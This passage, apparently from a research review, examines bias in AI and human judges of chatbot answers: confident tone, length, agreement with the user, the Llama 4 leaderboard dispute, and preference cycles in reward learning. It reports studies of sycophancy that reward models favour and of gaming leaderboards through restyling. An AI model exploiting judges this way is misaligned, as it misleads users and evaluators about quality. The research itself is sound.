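The same bias can look large in comparisons and small in scores. Suppose a judge forms a noise-free impression of each answer on the 7-point scale, and a confident tone adds 0.2 points to it. When the judge compares two otherwise equal answers, the confident one wins every time. If the judge instead scores them in whole numbers, the tone matters only when it pushes the impression past the threshold for the next score. That happens in about 20% of pairs, and the rest tie.

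Rounding hides the bias in most individual scores but does not remove it from the average. An extra point in 20% of cases raises the average by 0.2 points, which is the full effect of the tone. A reward model trained on many such scores would still learn to reward confidence, but it would also learn that confidence matters less than a fault that lowers the score by a whole point. Comparisons without noise would show whether confidence or the fault matters more only if some of them paired a confident but faulty answer with a plain but correct one.

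The tie rates suggest that the bias in the scores was small. Scores differed on only 7% to 15% of the supposedly equal pairs. If every difference was one point in favour of the restyled answer, style raised scores by at most 0.15 points on average. That could still determine which answer a policy selects from many of similar quality.

These tie rates probably depend on rounding. Each score is an average of the numbers 1 to 7, weighted by the probability that the judge gave to each, and two such averages would almost never be identical. The unrounded scores might show a more consistent preference for the restyled answers.

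### Whether scores are just less sensitive

A judge who gave every answer a 5 would never flip, but the scores would be useless. The low flip rate for scoring is therefore an advantage only if the scores reflect real differences in quality.

To test this, Tripathi and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers that broke one, two or three of the formatting rules. One prompt asked for a camera advertisement in double quotes that included the word "innovative" and put no more than four words in capitals. With neutral styling, the two larger judges usually ranked the correct answer above the faulty one in both scoring and pairwise comparison, especially when the faulty answer broke several rules. The researchers then made only the faulty answer assertive. Accuracy in comparisons fell sharply when that answer broke one or two rules, but accuracy in scoring hardly changed.

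This largely answers the objection for formatting rules. The judge's scores distinguished correct answers from faulty ones, even when the faulty ones sounded confident. However, formatting rules are easy to check without a second answer, and the prompt told the judge to check them one by one. The evaluability hypothesis predicts that separate evaluation should work best in such cases. The result doesn't show that a judge scoring one answer would notice a missing drug interaction or a weak argument.

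The MT-Bench experiment leaves a similar gap because it changed the style of the losing answers but never improved their content. If scores had also flipped in only 9% of cases after o3-mini corrected factual errors, the scores' resistance to style would be much less impressive. The ratio between the response to real improvements and the response to distractor features matters more than either figure alone.

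A shared liking for a confident tone could also explain part of the consistency that Anand found when LLM judges compared answers.

### Moving up a leaderboard by sounding confident

In their last experiment, Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a weak chatbot could move up a leaderboard by changing only its style. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots by Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses. One ranking used direct comparisons, and the other used scores converted into wins and losses. A language model then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, and the judges evaluated them again.

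In the ranking based on comparisons, the bottom three chatbots, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, all rose considerably when restyled. In the ranking based on scores, the low-ranked chatbots, GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, moved much less. But GPT-4 was the strongest of the six by most other measures, so a ranking that puts it near the bottom is not a good measure of quality, even if it is hard to manipulate. The two tests also restyled different chatbots, so the sizes of the shifts are not directly comparable.

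The rise under comparison is exploitation in the sense used earlier, but the researchers did the restyling themselves and did not train a policy on either kind of judgement. They did not test whether a trained policy would learn the same restyling, or how far it would take it.

### People and confident answers

People also trust confident answers too much. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo instructed several chatbots to answer in different styles, including cautious and assertive ones. One group of crowd workers, told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained various errors. Another group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked a sample of roughly 50 to 60 answers in each style themselves.

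| Style | Answers marked as factually wrong by crowd workers | By the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures exclude refusals. The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowd workers found the fewest there. The researchers' rates are uncertain because the samples were small, but the 22-point gap for assertive answers is far too large to be due to chance.

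Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. This alone does not show bias, because a good answer may deserve a confident tone. The error marks are better evidence of bias, since a confident tone does not make a statement true. A separate analysis found that factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did, so even the errors that workers noticed had a limited effect. Scores also rose with length until answers became repetitive.

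The workers gave scores and marked errors instead of choosing a winner, so these formats alone do not prevent a confident tone from influencing raters. But the workers always saw two answers to the same prompt together, so the study cannot show whether confidence would have influenced people more or less if they had seen one answer at a time.

Direct comparisons have a similar weakness. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgements of qualities such as accuracy instead of one overall verdict. This improved the language models' judgements of factual accuracy but did not significantly improve the crowd workers' evaluations.

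### Agreement with the user in comparison data

Agreeing with the user is another way to win approval without being right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 human comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train its models. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic model:

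P(A beats B) = σ(sum of weight × difference, over all features)

Each difference is +1 if A has more of the feature, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weights show how much each feature helps an answer win when everything else is the same. The model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. A win rate of 56% corresponds to only 0.24 units of reward in a Bradley-Terry model, but a policy could gain this reward whenever a user revealed an opinion.

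Sharma and colleagues also tested people with 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they prepared a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive reply that agreed. The agreeing reply was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowd workers without internet access compared each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and users who did might have been easier to persuade.

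The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 was itself trained partly on human comparisons and had a similar weakness. It preferred the agreeing reply to a bare correction 95% of the time, perhaps in part because the bare correction gave no explanation. It usually preferred the full correction to the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. When the researchers used it to select the best of 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic, about 75% of the selected replies on the hardest misconceptions agreed with the user. With a perfect judge, about 25% would have.

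Choosing the best of up to 32 replies from an ordinary model reduced some forms of sycophancy, and reinforcement learning increased some forms but not others. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human comparisons cannot be the only cause.

A later analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on how general this preference is. It used a language model to grade how strongly each answer supported the user's claims and whether the claims deserved support. The first row of the table covers all pairs, and the others cover particular kinds of claim. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

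| Kind of claim | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, both answers were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment, which collected judgements from people in five countries. Some of this preference is reasonable, since a good answer should agree with a valid claim. The clearest sign of harmful sycophancy is on Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured answers that supported mistaken moral or personal claims.

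All three datasets consist of comparisons, so the differences between them must come from something else, such as the annotators, their instructions or the conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters may choose the answer they personally enjoy, while Community Alignment annotators may think more explicitly about values. None of the datasets includes separate ratings of the same answers, so they cannot show whether side-by-side judging increases sycophancy.

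### Length and formatting on Chatbot Arena

The votes on Chatbot Arena provide evidence about style from real users on a large scale. The site ranks the chatbots with a Bradley-Terry model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the answers to this model:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × z)

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, and γ measures how much voters respond to it. Answers of 400 and 200 words give z = 0.33. Answers of 520 and 500 words give z = 0.02, and voters would hardly notice the difference. The researchers made similar adjustments for headings, bold text and lists.

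Suppose, for example, that chatbot A always writes twice as much as chatbot B and wins 55% of the votes. The ordinary model puts A ahead by 0.2 units. If votes for other chatbots show that γ is 0.6, length accounts for 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.2 units, and the adjusted model gives A and B the same strength.

Length affected the votes most, and formatting mattered much less. After the adjustment, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

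These changes show that style and votes are related, but not that style caused the votes. Li and colleagues point out that an answer that explains its reasoning is longer and often better. Adjusting for length therefore removes some real quality along with the bias. The adjustment can also miss styles that nobody measured. The site later added adjustments for emoji and emotional tone, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes adjustments for length, formatting and loading time on a rival site. Each added adjustment reduces the advantage a developer can get from one kind of restyling, but the developer can look for another kind that isn't adjusted for.

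### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick. The launch text, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". That version had reached second place, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but it was not the model people could download.

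The site, by then called LMArena, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Meta had put "experimental" in the model's name, and the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena changed its policies after the dispute. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

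The fall from second to 32nd place suggests that tuning for conversation can earn many votes. It is weaker evidence of exploitation than it looks, because Meta did not publish how the two versions differed, and the experimental version may have given better answers as well as more appealing ones. Showing exploitation would require comparing the two versions' accuracy and reasoning on the same prompts, or restyling one version's answers and seeing how the votes changed. The dispute also concerns a leaderboard, where a developer could study what voters liked and submit the version that did best, whereas a training process would have to find appealing features through the reward model.

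### Lawyers who scored or compared

Few studies have varied the protocol with human judges. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest to a human counterpart of Tripathi's experiments. They asked 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers under instructions to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. For some tasks, a lawyer scored three answers of different quality against a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points. For others, the lawyer compared three such answers in pairs.

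Lawyers identified the better answer 66.9% of the time with comparisons and 54.2% of the time with rubric scores, a difference of 12.7 points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6). Guessing would give 50%. When the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgements of each task, the ranking from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, and the ranking from rubrics had one of 0.15. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, while scoring one answer took 4.7. Eight language models also did better with comparisons.

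The better legal answers were usually longer, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Tripathi's. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues regenerated the worse answer in each pair to be longer than the better one, and had lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' original advantage over guessing, or roughly 11 of the 16.9 points, was associated with length. The remaining 6 points are close to the 4.2 points by which the rubric scores beat guessing.

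A judge who prefers longer answers will look accurate when the better answers are longer, and easily fooled when they are not. This could explain why comparison did so well on the lawyers' original pairs and so badly when Tripathi and colleagues gave the worse answer an appealing style. But length may be part of quality in legal work, where a thorough answer has to cover exceptions and unusual cases. The estimate also assumes that extra length helps a better answer as much as it helps a worse one.

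The lawyers' scores differ from ordinary single-item ratings in two ways. First, the lawyers used a rubric that breaks quality into separate criteria, and about three-quarters of the comparisons between answers on a single criterion were ties. One overall score from 1 to 7 might have recovered more of the intended order, but might also have been more easily influenced by length. Second, each lawyer scored three answers to the same task in a row, and so had the earlier ones in mind.

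People also don't always avoid ties when they compare. In the translation study by Song and colleagues, when professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, the resulting scores tied on about 7% of pairs. When they saw two translations and only stated a preference, they declared ties on 16% to 19%. Tripathi's LLM judges showed the reverse pattern. The difference comes partly from the scales, since error marks give much finer scores than whole numbers from 1 to 7. Still, the translators did call some translations equal, so the LLM judges' reluctance to declare a tie may not carry over to people.

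Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths only for comparisons, so they could not measure how much length influenced the rubric scores. Reversing the lengths for both protocols, and having some lawyers give each answer a single overall score, would show whether length sways people more when they see two answers together.

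## Cycles in comparison data

Comparisons, unlike average scores, can form a cycle in which annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles arise mainly when one judge relies on different attributes in different pairs, or when several judges who are each consistent disagree with one another.

### A judge who ignores small differences

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagines an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants, unless their IQ scores are within three points of each other, in which case he hires the more experienced one. This rule is sensible if the scores are unreliable, but it can produce a cycle. An annotator might similarly care most about accuracy but overlook a difference of one factual error. Suppose response A is lively and has two errors, B is less lively and has one, and C is dull and has none. The annotator prefers A to B and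 B to C because they are livelier, but prefers C to A because a difference of two errors is too large to overlook.

Tversky tried to produce such cycles with five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a probability of 7/24. Each of the others paid 25 cents less than the one before, and its probability of paying out was 1/24 higher, so the last paid $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Participants saw the probabilities only as shaded parts of a disc, so small differences were easy to ignore. Tversky invited 18 Harvard students to a first session and kept the eight whose choices fitted the expected pattern. Over five weeks, each of the eight chose 20 times between every pair of gambles.

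Six of the eight students made intransitive majority choices, and the intransitivity was significant for five of them by Tversky's test. One student took the higher payoff in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. Another described the rule almost exactly. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

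Because Tversky selected the students, these results don't show how common cycles are. The spacing of the options also matters. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the selection criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when the steps in probability were twice as large.

### Intransitive preferences or changing ones

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't show that the person ever had intransitive preferences. In their example, a professor meets a student three times a week at one of three places, A, B or C. Each time, the professor chooses between two of them and picks the one closer to that day's classroom. The professor has a consistent ranking of the three places each day, but the ranking changes with the classroom. Over many weeks, the professor chooses A over B, B over C and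 C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

Mixing consistent rankings can't produce every possible pattern, however. The choice rates must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The professor's rates give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. If all three rates around the cycle were 75%, the sum would be 1.25, and changes between consistent rankings could not explain the rates. The same limit applies to a group of people who each have a consistent ranking.

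Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against this condition and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unselected students and three sets of gambles. One student significantly violated the condition, in two of the three sets. Among 107 older datasets that pooled many people's choices, four had significant violations, about what chance would produce. These results are compatible with transitive preferences but don't prove them, because someone with a mild tendency to cycle could also satisfy the condition.

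Some later work offers evidence that real cycles exist. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which a cycle could be the most common pattern of choices. To see how this is possible, suppose three lotteries each pay one of three equally likely prizes. X pays $2, $4 or $9, Y pays $1, $6 or $8, and Z pays $3, $5 or $7. All three average $5, but X pays more than Y in five of the nine combinations of prizes, Y pays more than Z in five, and Z pays more than X in five. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle, even without making mistakes.

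*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to separate preferences from noise. People usually decide slowly when they are nearly indifferent, which is also when they make the most slips. Cycles caused by slips should therefore include slow choices. In two existing datasets on lotteries, participants' majority choices were intransitive on 20.6% and 15.4% of the possible cycles. Of these violations, 54% and 90% consisted entirely of choices that were fast for that participant. If speed were unrelated to cycling, only about one in eight three-choice cycles would be entirely fast.

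This is good evidence that some people's preferences really cycle, if fast choices reflect strong preferences. Many of the cycles followed Tversky's pattern, in which people accept a series of small trade-offs but reject them when the changes add up. But all these figures concern gambles, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for people comparing chatbot answers. To produce one, researchers would need the same person to compare all three pairs among three answers, preferably several times.

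### Counts from LLM judges

Cycles are easier to count in LLM judges. Tripathi and colleagues used two Llama-3 models to compare answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four candidate answers to each prompt. They counted a case as intransitive when the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. This happened in 10.8% of cases with the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter model. The definition may include ties between A and C, so the share of full cycles could be lower.

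Random errors alone could explain rates this high. If a judge has a fixed order and independently reverses each comparison with probability e, the three comparisons among any three items form a cycle with probability e × (1 − e). An error rate of about 8.3% would produce cycles in 7.6% of cases, and an error rate of about 12.3% would produce them in 10.8%. The small OpenAI judges that Yagubyan tested departed from their own majority verdicts on close pairs about that often. A judge who chose at random would form a cycle in 25% of cases.

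A model may also switch between several coherent rankings, as Regenwetter's professor does. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows how pooling a model's choices can then create a cycle that no single ranking contains.

Ranking several answers at once prevents cycles within that ranking, but the order of any two answers may then depend on the others in the list. When Tripathi and colleagues had the same judges rank three answers and then replaced one of the answers, the judges reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

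### Consistent annotators who form a cycle

Groups can produce cycles even if nobody in them slips or changes their mind. Suppose that three annotators score three answers from 1 to 7, and each would choose between any two answers in line with these scores:

| Annotator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Average | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

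The first and third annotators prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Each answer therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

The averages rank C first, B second and A last. This order contradicts the majority on two pairs, a conflict that averaging hides but doesn't resolve: two of the three annotators prefer A to B, and two of the three prefer B to C.

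The order of the averages also depends on how widely each annotator spreads their scores. If the second annotator had given 3, 5 and 4, and the third had given 4, 3 and 5, their individual rankings and the majorities would not change. But the averages would become 4.7 for A, 4.0 for B and 3.3 for C, which reverses the original order. That reversal is reasonable if the spread of the scores shows how much the annotators care, but arbitrary if some annotators merely avoid the ends of the scale.

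### How sampling breaks the tie

In a Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a reward gap of 0.69. Fitting the cycle would require three gaps that add up to 2.08, but the reward differences around any loop must add up to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that no single number per answer can fit a symmetric cycle. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit is three equal rewards, with a loss of 0.69 compared with 0.64 for a model that predicted the true majorities.

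Small differences in how often annotators see each pair then determine which answer the policy prefers. Suppose 40% of the comparisons are between A and B, and the other two pairs make up 30% each. The majorities are still two to one, but A's fitted reward is now 0.06 units above C's and 0.12 above B's, because getting the most common pair right reduces the loss most. If annotators had compared B and C most often, B would have come first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the general point that when preferences cycle, the policy that maximises reward depends critically on sampling biases in the training data.

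The effect of these small gaps depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty weight of β, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, A's probability rises from 33% to 54%. If β is 0.01, it rises to 99.8%, even though two-thirds of the annotators prefer C to A.

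Ratings don't have this weakness, since scoring A more often makes its average more precise without pushing it up or down. But they avoid it only by relying on the spread of each annotator's scores.

A more capable reward model does not remove the conflict. Dong and colleagues split the excess loss into one part caused by treating different responses as the same and another caused by preferences that no single scale fits. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, more detailed representations reduced the first part but increased the second, because the model could distinguish the responses that form cycles.

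### How likely majority cycles become

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can match every majority preference among a set of responses only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses to a prompt grows. With n responses and a fixed panel of at least three annotators,

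P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂ × n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result assumes that each annotator independently draws a strict ranking from a Luce model. In this model every response has a positive weight, and an annotator picks the first-placed response with probability proportional to its weight, then picks the second from those that remain, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed limits, so no response can become hopelessly bad as n grows.

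Cycles become more common as responses are added because there are more sets of three that could form one. If three annotators rank three responses completely at random, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, produce a cycle in the majority preference. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so about seven would cycle on average.

The result does not require the number of annotators to grow, although Dong and colleagues describe it that way. Adding annotators can remove cycles. Under the Luce model, an annotator ranks one response above another with probability equal to the first one's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. If all the weights differ, the majorities in a large enough panel follow the order of the weights and contain no cycle. The theorem therefore applies to the votes of a limited panel and doesn't show that a whole population's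 preferences cycle. A population's preferences can cycle only if its members disagree in a more structured way, as the three annotators do.

The constants depend on the size of the panel and the limits on the weights, so the theorem doesn't establish how many responses are needed in practice. A cycle may also do little harm if it involves only mediocre responses. If one response wins a majority against each of the others, a policy can give that response, and any cycle among the rest doesn't matter. But Liu and colleagues show that such a winner also becomes less likely as responses are added. With three annotators, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n responses.

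### Models that can represent a cycle

A model can represent cycles if it scores pairs instead of single responses. The most direct method gives both responses to a language model, which predicts the winner. This is expensive for many candidates, since 64 answers form 2,016 pairs. A general preference model instead converts each response into a vector, a short list of numbers, and calculates the score for a pair from the two vectors:

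score(i, j) = vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

The matrix W ensures that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score. In two dimensions, we can picture each response as an arrow on a circle that beats every arrow less than half a turn clockwise from it. Three arrows spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle. No fourth arrow can beat all three, because the three don't all fit within one half of the circle. A two-dimensional model therefore can't represent a response that is better than every response in the cycle.

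Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, solve this by adding an ordinary reward to the score:

score(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ

A sufficiently high reward lets one answer beat all the others, while the second part represents any cycle among the rest. On artificial data with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beat them all, this hybrid learned both patterns, and the two-dimensional model did not learn the cycle. Huang and colleagues also trained each type of model on the same public comparisons and tested it on RewardBench 2:

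| Reward model | Built on Gemma-2B | Built on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| General preference model, better of two sizes | 56.4 | 70.1 |
| Hybrid, better of two sizes | 57.6 | 71.0 |

The hybrid's advantage of about one point may not be reliable, because removing individual parts of its design changed the score by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones, and these results don't show that the improvement came from cycles in human preferences.

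### Policies that seek an equilibrium

A preference model gives no single number to maximise, so training needs a different goal. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced, treats training as a game between two policies that each try to produce the preferred response. The procedure in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) has two steps. The developer first fits a model of the probability that people prefer one response to another. The developer then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

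maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. In the three-annotator example, the equilibrium policy gives each answer a third of the time. Any opponent then wins half of the comparisons, whereas a policy that always gave A would lose to C two-thirds of the time. Comparing one pair more often makes the estimate for that pair more precise but does not favour either answer.

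The equilibrium can differ sharply from the Bradley-Terry result. Suppose that 80% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. If the pairs are sampled equally, a Bradley-Terry model gives A the highest reward, but the equilibrium policy chooses C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. However, Liu and colleagues prove that if one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer.

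Randomising protects minority tastes when people disagree about style or opinion. It is less attractive when the cycle comes from errors of judgement, because the policy will sometimes give a worse answer. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also objects that planning for the strongest opponent may be too pessimistic a goal for a language model. An equilibrium also inherits any bias that the judges share. If every judge prefers a confident but false answer to the alternatives, the policy will always give that answer.

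Recent work has made equilibria easier to compute. Most algorithms penalize moving away from a reference model, which shifts the equilibrium they find. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou et al., 2025) proves that one algorithm reaches the original equilibrium without this penalty, with an error that shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step after an initial period. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability, which is hard to justify for language models because they could produce a huge number of useless responses. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a policy against several opponents at once and reports better results on instruction-following tests than two-player methods.

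Huang and colleagues tested their hybrid with a self-play method, in which the policy generates several answers and learns to favour those that beat the others. They trained Gemma-2-9B and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The original model scored 38.4%. Self-play with a Bradley-Terry model raised this to 48.8%, and their full method reached 52.2%. A model that can't represent cycles therefore achieved three-quarters of the improvement. The full method also changed the training schedule, and the judge was a GPT model, so the remaining 3.4 points can't be attributed to cycles in human preferences.

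### Whether a policy can profit from a cycle

Economists have long argued that others can profit from a person's intransitive preferences. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) describe the "money pump", a person who pays a little to exchange B for A, A for C, and C for B, and ends up with B again and less money.

A policy can't gain reward by cycling through answers if a fixed reward model gives each answer one number. Whatever it gains by switching from B to A and from A to C, it loses by switching back to B. Cyclic preferences therefore don't lead to a positive reward cycle like the one in the dog-training experiments.

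Repeated training might allow something similar. Suppose a developer releases a new version of a chatbot whenever people prefer it to the current one, and preferences follow the three-annotator cycle. The developer replaces a version that answers B with one that answers A, then with one that answers C, then with one that answers B again. Each new version wins two-thirds of its comparisons with the version it replaces, but the last version is identical to the first.

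There seems to be no published experiment in which a policy exploits cycles in human judgements. The closest theoretical work is by Dong and colleagues, who analyse a loop that fits a reward model, shifts the policy towards answers with higher rewards and repeats. They show that this process can settle only where all the remaining answers have the same reward, but they do not show that a policy gains anything by moving around a cycle. Huang and colleagues built artificial cycles to see whether models could learn them, but did not test whether a policy could exploit them.

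A developer can detect circling by testing each new version against several older ones. In the example, the version that answers C beats the previous version but loses two-thirds of its comparisons with the one before that.
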